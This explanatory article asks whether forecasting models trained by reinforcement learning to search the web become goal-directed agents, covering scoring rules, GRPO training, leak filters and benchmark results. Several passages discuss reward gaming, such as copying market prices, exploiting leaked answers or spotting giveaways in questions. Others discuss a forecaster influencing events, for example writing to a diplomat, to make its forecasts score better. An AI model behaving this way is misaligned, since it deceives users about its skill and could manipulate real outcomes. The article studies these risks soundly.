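# Do forecasting systems trained by reinforcement learning to search the web become goal-directed agents?

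## What is a forecasting agent, and what would count as agency in one?

A forecasting agent is a language model that uses tools to gather information over several steps, then reports a probability for a future event. Its tools are a search engine, a program that fetches web pages, and sometimes a code interpreter. Since 2025 several teams have trained language models to forecast by reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts a task many times and a computed reward is used to make the better attempts more likely to recur. In 2026 some teams included searching in that training, so the score of the final forecast also shapes how the model searches.

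A predictor outputs a probability from the information it receives and takes no other action. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building predictors instead of agents, reasoning that a system that only answers questions has little occasion to plan or to act on the world. A forecaster that learns to do its own research falls between the two. It still outputs a probability, but it first acts to gather information, and training reinforces whatever actions came before a good forecast. Engineers call such a system an agent because it calls tools in a loop, whether or not it has anything like a goal.

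### One question, answered two ways

Polymarket, a prediction market where traders bet money on events, listed the question "Will Donald Trump have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30?" On 11 June 2026, the price implied a probability of 11%. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) put the question to a forecasting agent they had trained and allowed it to use only information from before that date.

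A predictor would start from the text of the question, the date, the rules for settling it (Trump had to attend in person, and talks through mediators did not count) and perhaps a bundle of news articles. It would return a probability, say 0.15. If the bundle lacked a crucial article, the predictor could not search for it. Many forecasting systems end with a step like this. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design: a model writes search queries, software runs them against older news and ranks the results, and a model forecasts from what comes back. Programmers fix the order of these steps in advance.

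The agent began its attempt with an estimate of 0.15. (Researchers call one complete attempt, from the first reasoning step or tool call to the submitted forecast, a rollout.) The agent first searched for Trump's policy on Iran and found mostly history of the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal. It then tried to open a Wikipedia article, but a filter meant to exclude information from after 11 June blocked the page. A second search returned an article from August 2024. By the time the agent used its third and last search, its estimate had fallen to 0.08.

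That search returned an Al Jazeera article of 21 April 2026, in which Trump spoke of a nuclear agreement then under negotiation. The agent raised its estimate to 0.75. It then opened the article and inferred that the talks were running through intermediaries in Pakistan. After returning to the rule about attending in person, it submitted 0.20. The question resolved No.

### Scoring a probability

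The standard measure of such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25. The agent's final forecast of 0.20 scored 0.04. If it had stopped at 0.75, it would have scored 0.56. But its initial forecast of 0.15 would have scored 0.0225, better than the forecast it reached after its research, and the market's 0.11 would have scored better still. One outcome is very weak evidence about whether the research helped, so finding out requires averaging scores over many questions.

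The other common measure is the log score, which Lee and colleagues define as y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). This is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so higher is better and zero is perfect. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score (in natural logarithms) is −4.6. If the forecast was 0.1%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log score falls to −6.9, and it has no lower bound. Afifi and colleagues chose the Brier score for training partly because a bounded reward makes learning less erratic.

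Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. For the Brier score the proof takes a line. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the report, and it reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. If q = 0.20, an honest report of 0.20 has an expected score of 0.16, an exaggerated report of 0.05 has an expected score of 0.1825, and a hedged report of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25. The expected log score, q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), is highest when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which also gives p = q.

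A forecaster can report its beliefs honestly and still be badly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often the events happen. For example, it might sincerely assign a probability of 0.20 to each of many events, half of which occur.

The proof also holds q fixed. The leftover term, q(1 − q), is largest when q is 0.5 and zero when q is 0 or 1. No choice of report can reduce it, but a forecaster may be able to reduce it by learning more before it answers or, if it has the means, by influencing the event to make its outcome more certain. Properness concerns only the report, so it doesn't favour learning over influencing the event.

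### Learning from the score

In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the model attempts a question whose answer the trainers can check. A program scores only the final forecast, not the searches or the reasoning, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. Afifi and colleagues used one minus the Brier score as the reward, so the 0.20 forecast on Iran would receive 0.96. An attempt that ended without a forecast received 0.55, less than the 0.75 that a forecast of 0.5 guarantees.

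Raw rewards of this kind are hard to learn from, because questions differ so much. A reward of 0.87 is excellent on a true coin-flip and mediocre on a question that everyone considers settled. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics, deals with this by running several rollouts on the same question and comparing each reward with the group's average. Afifi and colleagues ran eight per question. Four invented ones, all on the Iran question, are enough to show the arithmetic:

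| Forecast | Brier score | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | +0.129 |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.9600 | +0.091 |
| 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.8775 | +0.009 |
| 0.60 | 0.3600 | 0.6400 | −0.229 |

The average reward is 0.869. The algorithm makes what the model wrote in the three rollouts above that average more likely, and what it wrote in the last one less likely. (The usual version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.) In the basic form of the method, the same number applies to everything the model wrote in a rollout. A search query therefore gets credit for the forecast that followed it, even if the query was useless. Useful queries become more likely than useless ones only over many rollouts.

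The boldest forecast, 0.05, gained most here, although 0.20 may have been the fairer reading of the evidence. If it was, about one similar question in five will resolve Yes, and on that question a forecast of 0.05 will score 0.90, which is worse than the 0.64 for a forecast of 0.20. Over enough questions, 0.20 will have the better average score, but the individual training updates are noisy. Lee and colleagues list this noise among the main difficulties of training forecasters.

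### Four things "agentic" can mean

In the loosest sense, agency means seeking information in order to score better. The agent opened the Al Jazeera article because, according to its written reasoning, the page might hold the key information. Opening a page brings no reward except through the final forecast, so this is instrumental behaviour, an action taken because it helps to reach a goal and not because it is itself rewarded. Yet a model with a fixed habit of searching three times and reading whatever came up would have left much the same record. Distinguishing habit from purpose requires varying the situation to see whether the model searches more when there is more to learn and stops when there is not.

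A forecaster might also score better without foresight, by copying the market price or finding a page that reveals the result. Afifi and colleagues' agent did neither on the Iran question. Market tools were available in this version of the test, but the agent never called them, though the price would have earned it a better score. Its first step included a reminder to keep outcome words out of its searches. Other models have relied on the price when they had it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Copying a price that the testers supply is hardly misconduct, but it isn't forecasting skill either, and a reward computed from the outcome alone cannot distinguish copying from skill. Lee and colleagues add that a forecasting model can gain reward without sound reasoning more easily than models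 can in most other reinforcement learning tasks.

Outcome influence, by contrast, means raising the forecast score by changing the event or how predictable it is. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and Lee and colleagues count self-fulfilling predictions among the technology's risks. An effect on the event can easily look like an aim. A widely read forecast of 2% might discourage a negotiator even if the forecaster didn't intend it to. A forecaster would be an agent in a much stronger sense if it picked its number, or wrote to a diplomat, because doing so would make the outcome easier to predict. Neither kind of influence is possible when the question has already resolved, like the one about Iran.

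Another sense of agency is the pursuit of goals on tasks other than forecasting. Afifi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model that could still do unrelated work after the training. The habits it learned might carry over to that work, or they might appear only when it uses the forecasting tools. This sense is the closest to what people fear when they speak of goal-directed AI. We can test for it only by comparing the model's behavior on other tasks before and after the training.

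A system can have one of these properties without the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for the next. It could search persistently and purposefully for information yet have no tendency to influence the events it forecasts. If accuracy training usually produces systems like this, a predictor that gains a search engine keeps most of the safety that people hoped for from predictors. If the training also teaches systems to take shortcuts, or to influence events where they can, then rewarding accuracy is less safe than it looks.

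### How accurate AI forecasters were in late 2026

By late 2026 people had reason to rely on these forecasts, which gives the question of agency practical importance. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the unusually accurate human forecasters made famous by the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. ForecastBench is the institute's running test of AI forecasts. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI, and a test of the hypothesis that it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. By October, Harford put the typical superforecaster at 68.9 on the benchmark's index, the best AI at 68.8 and ordinary people at 62.8. The index runs from 50 for a forecaster who always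 answers 0.5 to 100 for an infallible one. A forecaster who always gave a 68.9% probability to what then happened would score 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

Good Judgment, which has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human figures date from 2024 and come from individuals working largely alone. The institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. The ForecastBench results as of 11 August raise a further doubt. Dominus (2026) reviewed them and, after allowing for the fact that 527 entrants were tested, found none, human or machine, that had clearly beaten the market price it received with the question.

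Results from live contests against current human forecasters are consistent with the benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, considers such tournaments closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article whose listed author is an AI agent, reports that the London company Mantic, fifth in August, finished ahead of all 676 participants.

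Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, FutureEval, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professionals took the top four individual places in that round, but their team led by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

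Alexander (2026) concluded in November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Alexander notes that questions about AI are one exception. In the summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics within the year, and AI did solve one.

Most of this record comes from systems that follow a research routine written by programmers. Cassi's routine generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the search results, and combines forecasts from several models. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the typical AI forecaster as a general model that a surrounding program leads through a long research process. The accuracy of these systems doesn't show how reinforcement learning affects a forecaster's behavior.

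The agent that Afifi and colleagues trained to run its own searches had a mean score of 0.254 on 265 new questions (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with the same tools, at 0.256. Answering 0.5 to every question would have scored 0.25, and the market scored 0.189. The researchers made the test hard by hiding the market price and keeping only questions on which it was between 10% and 90%.

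## How is a forecaster trained to do its own research?

Training a model on the scores of its forecasts requires questions whose outcomes are available to the trainers but not to the model. Most teams use questions that have already resolved. A language model's training text doesn't include the results of events that happened after its developers finished collecting it, so last month's election can serve as a future event, as long as nothing else reveals the result.

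Some teams use frozen-context training, in which they collect the evidence beforehand and the model learns only to forecast from it. Others use in-loop research training, in which the model also learns to gather the evidence itself.

### Evidence collected in advance

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example of frozen-context training. The researchers took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and picked a random date for each between its opening and its scheduled close. They retrieved news headlines from before that date and pasted them into the prompt. A 14-billion-parameter model read the prompt, reasoned and gave one probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. The researchers trained it on the questions in date order and used each only once, because on a second pass it would simply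 learn how events had turned out.

The team later mixed in 100,000 questions that software had written. The best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, scored 0.190 on 1,265 new questions. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and the market scored 0.151.

Prediction markets offer a limited supply of questions, and a model that reasons badly about a yes-or-no question still has an even chance of being rewarded. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore used one language model to write questions from about 248,000 news articles and another to check them, which left 52,183 questions. The questions are open-ended (for example, who will become Ukraine's next prime minister), and the forecaster gives an answer and the probability that it is right. Software searched a fixed archive of news and put up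 to five passages into each prompt, all from at least a month before the question resolved. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model about fifteen times its size.

In a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines Lab, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, Mantic described a version with much richer evidence. Research agents investigated about 10,000 questions, and gpt-oss-120b learned to forecast from stored summaries of their findings. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Without the research, training added only about 3 points instead of 7, and the model never reached 38.6.

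In the weaker run, Mantic removed both the research context and the tools the model uses to set out different scenarios for when an event might happen, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Afifi and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite it as evidence that research context drives most of the gain from training.

An Oxford thesis gives more direct evidence of a ceiling. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on short news summaries and rewarded them for matching Polymarket's prices. The smallest model started well behind, but all three finished at about the same level. Levy concluded that the summaries had become the bottleneck. A frozen-context model cannot check the summary it is given. In one case, the summary wrongly implied that a question about a ceasefire between Israel and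 Iran had resolved Yes, and the trained model answered 100% when the market price was below 1%.

The design is still in use. *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe in Thinking Machines Lab's documentation, gives the model reference material from a historical snapshot but no tools.

### A worked case of training with search

Afifi and colleagues moved the research into the rollout. They built a replayed training environment from resolved questions, with tools that return only information from before the forecast date, or cutoff. The 2,113 training questions come from Polymarket, and about 40% are on politics and 34% on cryptocurrency and finance. The cutoff is 7 to 90 days before each question resolved.

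The model receives the question, the rules for settling it and the cutoff, and then has up to ten turns. It can search the web, open a page (which another model summarizes), look up financial or economic data that stop at the cutoff, read Wikipedia as it stood at the time, extrapolate a trend, or submit its probability. The environment accepts at most three searches, including any that find nothing. The model is instructed to include its current probability and its evidence for and against with every tool call, so the record of the Iran question shows how the agent's estimate changed.

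The search engine covers today's web, which is full of articles about how things turned out. Everything that the tools return therefore passes through three filters:

- A blocklist excludes prediction-market sites and known copies of them.
- A program reads publication dates, drops results from after the cutoff and deletes lines that contain later facts.
- Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, compares each remaining result with the question and the cutoff and decides whether to keep it. This can catch undated pages and indirect clues.

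Afifi and colleagues tested five models on the last task, using examples with known answers. Haiku made no mistakes, but the other four threw out too much valid evidence.

Strict filtering limits what an agent can read. When Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the Iran question, the filter rejected a Wikipedia article because it contained the date 18 June 2026, a week after the cutoff. The filter also blocked the trained agent from reading a page from the American Iranian Council, although the article it was following up dated from August 2024 and could hardly have revealed a meeting in June 2026. An agent in this environment learns to do research with some pages missing, and some of its habits may be responses to those gaps.

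The questions themselves can leak answers. When Chandak and colleagues generated questions from news articles, over 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer in their own text. Training on questions without removing these leaks made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for giveaways. Search rankings can also leak information about the future, because a later event may move an old article up the results.

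The choice of questions can also reveal an outcome. Suppose that in July a trainer collects resolved questions of the form "Will this happen before December?" Most of them will have resolved early because the event happened. Turtel and colleagues dealt with this in their test set by keeping only questions whose original closing date had passed.

Each training step in *Do Your Own Research* used 64 questions with eight rollouts per question. After 33 steps, the model had produced 16,896 rollouts and seen nearly every question once. The team hid the market price during training too, so the model could earn reward only by using its research and prior knowledge.

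The trained model's narrow lead over Claude Opus 4.5 grew slightly on the 104 test questions where market odds were most uncertain. It scored 0.274 on these, compared with 0.281 for Opus and 0.232 for the market. Training more clearly improved how often the model submitted a forecast, which rose from 79% of questions to nearly 100%. It also reduced the model's expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, from 0.185 to 0.128. However, calibration error also fell from 0.170 to 0.103 in a run with search switched off, so a model can improve its calibration this way without learning to search.

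### What enters the objective, and what stays out of the loss

For frozen-context training, the quantity to maximize is

J(θ) = E[1 − (p − y)²], where p ~ π(· | q, c)

Here π is the model with weights θ, q is the question, c is the evidence, p is the forecast and y is the outcome. E denotes the average over the dataset, which consists of triples (q, c, y), and over the forecasts that the model might give. For *Do Your Own Research* the quantity is

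J(θ) = E[1 − (p(τ) − y)²], where τ ~ π ⊗ ℰ

The model π and the environment ℰ of date-restricted tools together produce a rollout τ, at the end of which the model submits a probability p(τ). The reward is the same as before, but the dataset now holds only pairs (q, y), because the model gathers the evidence during the rollout. The evidence therefore depends on the weights, and a change in the weights can raise the score by improving either the evidence or the forecast that the model makes from given evidence.

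Training must then decide which parts of a rollout to reinforce. Consider a rollout with two searches, leaving out the written reasoning. If a₁ and a₂ are the queries, o₁ and o₂ are the results, and T is the probability that the tools return a given result, the probability of the whole rollout is

π(a₁ | q) × T(o₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | q, a₁, o₁) × T(o₂ | a₂) × π(p | q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂)

The algorithm takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and calculates how each term changes with the weights. The T terms do not change at all, because the model's weights have no effect on what a search engine returns for a given query. If A is the rollout's reward minus the group average, the update is proportional to

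A × [∇ log π(a₁ | q) + ∇ log π(a₂ | q, a₁, o₁) + ∇ log π(p | q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂)]

So rewarding a good forecast makes both the forecast and the queries that led to it more likely. The search results appear only to the right of the bars, as text the model has already read when it chooses what to do next.

A rollout is one long text in which the model's own words alternate with the results of its searches. Training on all of this text would teach the model to write the results as well. After a good forecast based on a news article, the model would become more likely to write a similar article itself, when it should only become more likely to search for one. Trainers prevent this by masking the results, which means leaving them in the text for the model to read but giving them zero weight in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mask the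 prompt and the tools' responses, and train on the reasoning, the tool calls and the forecast.

The mask affects a lot of text. In *Do Your Own Research*, the average rollout had about 36,000 tokens (word fragments) of input, including the instructions, and 2,200 tokens of model output.

### Several dates for one event

AlphaBet, the system that Ye and colleagues trained, searches a stored archive of news instead of the live web. Its search tool returns only articles dated no later than the forecast date. Its page reader opens only articles that the search has returned, and its Python tool has no network access. If an article has no publication date, the archive uses the date on which a program collected it, which can't be earlier than the date it was published.

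A fixed archive also lets every agent search the same documents. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on an archive of 15 million documents, and its benchmark can detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004.

AlphaBet's main innovation is to ask about the same event on several dates. Ye and colleagues made 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 Polymarket events. The model might forecast an event a month ahead, when little evidence exists, and again when the outcome is nearly clear. They scored every forecast of an event against its eventual outcome. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, using 16 rollouts per task.

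Many of the questions have more than two options, so Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors over all the options. This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and a yes-or-no forecast scores twice its usual value. The results on two sets of questions from March to May 2026 were as follows (lower is better):

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 0.680 |
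| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| The same model, trained with OpenForecaster's method | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates, with a notebook | 0.630 | 0.545 |
| AlphaBet, several dates, no notebook | 0.626 | 0.528 |

On Forecast-Dojo, the best version also picked the right outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training. Its Brier score was close to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.624.

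The table contains the closest thing to a direct comparison of frozen-context and in-loop training, because the same base model was trained both ways. The in-loop version did better on both sets of questions. On Forecast-Dojo, the frozen-context version did worse than the untrained model when it had to search for itself. But the two methods used different questions and rewards, so searching during training may not explain the whole difference.

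Training on several dates helped most for forecasts made long before the event. It improved the score over training on one date by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The notebook, in which the model could leave notes for its next forecast on the same event, did not help. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because the model gets no reward for writing notes that improve later forecasts.

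### Dated copies of the web

A replayed environment can also imitate the web as it was on a past date. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the blogger Metal Ivy, describes an agent whose page reader silently fetches pages from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The agent's search tool covers old versions of Wikipedia and a news service, and the agent can look up Google search trends and financial data as of the forecast date. Metal Ivy saw no sign that the model realized it was working in the past.

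Metal Ivy is almost certainly Amit Levy, because the pen name is an anagram of that name and the post describes an Oxford thesis with the same design and the same plateau.

The thesis also reports a failed first attempt at in-loop training. Levy gave models of up to 14 billion parameters a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia and rewarded their forecasts according to real outcomes, but the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributed this to the noise in single outcomes, and added in an October 2026 note that a flaw in the standard form of GRPO had probably made the problem worse.

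The later attempt used a much larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, and more tools. On 100 questions from a Metaculus benchmark of spring 2026, the trained model comfortably beat larger closed models and was still improving with further training. A hundred questions is a small sample, but there is also some evidence from outside the replayed environment, where one version won a few hundred dollars in live Metaculus tournaments in March 2026. The author also found that an agent could train with as few as three tool calls per question and then make good use of ten, which saves a lot of money because training cost grows with the square of the rollout's length.

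Mantic has used this approach at the largest scale. In its March post, it named retrieval inside the training loop as a next step, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), published in November, reports the result. Mantic trained the agent from a model called Inkling 2 Small. In a single rollout, the agent researches a question, runs code and submits a probability distribution.

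Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi had resolved about 848,000 numerical questions in 2026. Only about 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates, trivial questions, and questions on topics such as sports and cryptocurrency prices, so it generated 45,000 questions from the news, such as how many vessels Japan's Foreign Ministry would report as remaining in the Persian Gulf.

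Outside data services also limit how many requests they accept. With thousands of rollouts running at once, those limits would have stretched the training run to about nine years, so Mantic built its own dated databases, including a searchable copy of Wikipedia's entire revision history.

On 200 new numerical questions, the agent was roughly as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at its medium setting and cost one-fifteenth as much per forecast. The questions came from three public platforms and Mantic's own. The improvement carried over from the generated questions to the public ones, which suggests the agent learned more than the style of its question generator. To reduce noise in the reward, Mantic combined the outcome score with a score against forecasts from a group of leading models.

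### Learning from events that have not happened yet

In a live environment, the model forecasts future events and receives its reward after they resolve. No leak filter is needed because the outcomes don't exist yet when the model makes its forecasts. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) runs such an environment on a daily cycle.

Each day, software visits 72 websites and turns what it finds into about 2,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. It removes unsuitable questions and keeps 500 across a range of subjects. At 20:00 the model receives those that should resolve the next day. It attempts each question four times, and in each attempt it must search the web at least once before giving a probability.

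The reward can't be calculated until the outcome is known, so the system stores each rollout with its queries, search results and forecast. At 20:30 the following evening, it tries to retrieve the outcomes from the original sources. Where it succeeds, it calculates the reward, the negative Brier score, and then uses GRPO to update the weights from the completed rollouts. Like AlphaBet, it treats the queries as the model's actions and masks the search results.

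Waiting even a day for outcomes wastes some of the model's work. Over five days of observation, the system could not retrieve an outcome for about 36% of the questions, because the source had not yet published it or the event had been postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues discard those questions and the work done on them, so at that rate about 320 of the day's 500 questions contribute to the update. The daily cycle also limits what the model can practise, since every question concerns the next day. A replayed environment can offer questions with months between forecast and outcome and score them immediately.

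Han and colleagues trained three small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They tested each day's version of the models on the same 500 new questions, so that some days' news being harder to predict could not distort the comparison. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, and Brier scores and calibration improved. On a separate set of daily questions in several formats, some of the trained models outscored GPT-5.4 with web search.

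These results show that a forecaster that searches the web can be trained with delayed rewards, but not what it learned to search for. FutureWorld lets the agent visit prediction-market sites, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the prices there can give it a substantial advantage. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to look up the market's forecast. The agent in FutureWorld also acts before the event, so it could in principle influence the outcome.

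## Why does a reward for accuracy alone teach an agent to look for information?

In FutureWorld, AlphaBet and the training run by Afifi and colleagues, the model gets no direct reward for searching. Ye and colleagues subtract penalties from AlphaBet's score for malformed answers and calls to tools that don't exist, but a valid search doesn't directly change the score, and the agent may make up to 200 tool calls per forecast. Searching still helps, because an agent that knows more can make a forecast with a better expected score.

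### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to forecast whether a ballot measure will pass, and what it knows at the start supports a probability of 0.5. Reporting 0.5 gives an expected Brier score of 0.25. One search would turn up a poll, which the agent thinks is equally likely to show the measure ahead or behind. The agent's probability should rise to 0.8 if the measure is ahead and fall to 0.2 if it is behind. In either case, its expected score is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

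Another search would turn up early-voting figures. Three times in four these agree with the poll, which moves a probability of 0.8 to 0.9. Otherwise they contradict it, which moves the probability back to 0.5. (After an unfavourable poll, the moves are from 0.2 to 0.1 or back to 0.5.) The expected score becomes

¾ × (0.9 × 0.1) + ¼ × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.13

Now let each search add a cost of 0.05 to the score, where lower is still better:

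| What the agent reads | Expected Brier score | Score plus search costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The poll | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| The poll and the early-voting figures | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Finding the poll improves the score by 0.09, which is more than the penalty for a search. The early-voting figures improve it by only 0.03, which is less than the penalty, so the agent does best to stop after one search. If the penalty were below 0.03, or zero, the agent would do best to make both searches.

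The expected improvement from a search is the variance of the probability after it. Call the probability before the search q and the probability after it q′. On average q′ must equal q, because an agent that expected the search to raise its probability should have raised it already. The average of q′(1 − q′) is therefore q(1 − q) minus the variance of q′. The poll moves the probability up or down by 0.3, so its expected improvement is 0.3², or 0.09. A source that can't move the probability has an expected improvement of zero, and no source has a negative one, since a variance can't be negative.

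The model doesn't need to know any of this for training to reinforce searching. With one minus the Brier score as the reward, rollouts that find the poll get an average reward of 0.84, and rollouts that don't search get 0.75. Over many questions, GRPO makes such searches more likely, even though a misleading poll will sometimes lower the reward. So an agent could pick up a habit of searching without ever estimating what a search is worth.

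### The information gap and the reporting gap

A forecaster can lose points by missing evidence or by misjudging the evidence it has. Ye and colleagues prove that these losses add up exactly to the total shortfall. For a single forecast, let q be the probability supported by all the evidence available on the forecast date, let q_H be the probability supported by H, the evidence that the agent actually found, and let p be the probability it reports. D(q, p) stands for the expected score lost by reporting p when the true probability is q. Their Proposition 1, for one forecast, is

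J* − J = E[D(q, q_H) + D(q_H, p)]

J is the agent's expected score (higher is better), and J* is the expected score of a forecaster who has taken in all the available evidence and reports q. D(q, q_H) is the information gap, and D(q_H, p) is the reporting gap. If an agent forecasts the same event on several dates, the gaps are summed over those dates. Because J* doesn't depend on the agent, maximizing J is the same as minimizing the sum of the gaps.

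The proof starts from the difference between the ideal forecaster's score and the agent's. If S(p, Y) is the score for reporting p when the outcome is Y, adding and subtracting S(q_H, Y) splits that difference in two:

[S(q, Y) − S(q_H, Y)] + [S(q_H, Y) − S(p, Y)]

The event has probability q given all the available evidence, so the left-hand bracket has an average of D(q, q_H). The event has probability q_H given only what the agent found, so the right-hand bracket has an average of D(q_H, p). Neither average can be negative, because under a proper scoring rule no report scores better on average than the true probability.

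For a yes-or-no question with the Brier score, the information gap is (q − q_H)² and the reporting gap is (q_H − p)². (Both are twice as large on Ye and colleagues' scale.) Suppose the agent in the example reads the poll, which supports 0.8, but skips the early-voting figures and reports a cautious 0.7. Its reporting gap is 0.01. Its information gap is 0.01 if the figures would have raised the probability to 0.9, and 0.09 if they would have lowered it back to 0.5. These cases have probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, so the information gap averages 0.03. The uncertainty that would remain even after reading the figures adds 0.13, so the agent's expected score is 0.13 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.17.

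The proof assumes that the agent's evidence reveals nothing about the outcome beyond what the dated archive contains, and that the agent has no effect on the event. Even under these assumptions, the result doesn't guarantee that training will improve an agent's research. The reward depends on the sum of the gaps, so an agent can raise its score by reading the same articles and judging them better.

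To separate the effect of finding better evidence from that of using evidence better, Ye and colleagues collected the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before training and those that AlphaBet, the trained version, found. They had several models forecast from each set without tools. On their 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 0.702 with its own articles and 0.686 with AlphaBet's. AlphaBet scored 0.642 with the untrained model's articles and 0.628 with its own. The total improvement, from 0.702 to 0.628, is 0.074, and better evidence accounts for only about a fifth of it.

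GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also forecast better from AlphaBet's articles, by 0.011 and 0.012, so the articles were more useful in general, not just to the model that chose them. The reward therefore improved the model's research, but it improved its judgment more. One likely reason is that the untrained model could already search. It scored 0.801 with no articles, and the articles it found for itself improved its score by 0.099. The remaining information gap is unknown, because measuring it would require knowing what probability the whole archive supports.

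### Free information never hurts an ideal forecaster

The value of research on any one question is limited. The agent in the example can't gain more than 0.25 however much it reads, because no Brier score is below zero. Usually it can gain less, since the available evidence seldom settles a question about the future. Once the agent has found everything relevant, its information gap is zero and more searching has no value.

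But a worthless search does no harm either. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse can calculate its chances from a little evidence or a lot, and each probability is correct relative to the evidence used. Ayer asked why it is better to bet on the probability based on more evidence.

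Good compares choosing an act now with making a free observation and then choosing. Let P(Hᵢ) be the probability of hypothesis i, let P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) be the probability of observing result k if that hypothesis is true, and let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act j in that case. Result k contributes the following to the expected utility of act j:

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

Someone who chooses without looking must pick one act for all results, so the most they can get is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). If they look first, they can pick the best act for each result and get Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). The second value can't be smaller, because the act that was best without looking is still available after every result. It is larger unless the same act is best for every result. For a forecaster, the acts are the probabilities it could report and the utility is its score.

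Torsell traces the argument back to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) describes Graham Oddie's version, in which the goal is accuracy itself. In that version, gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs and very often raises it.

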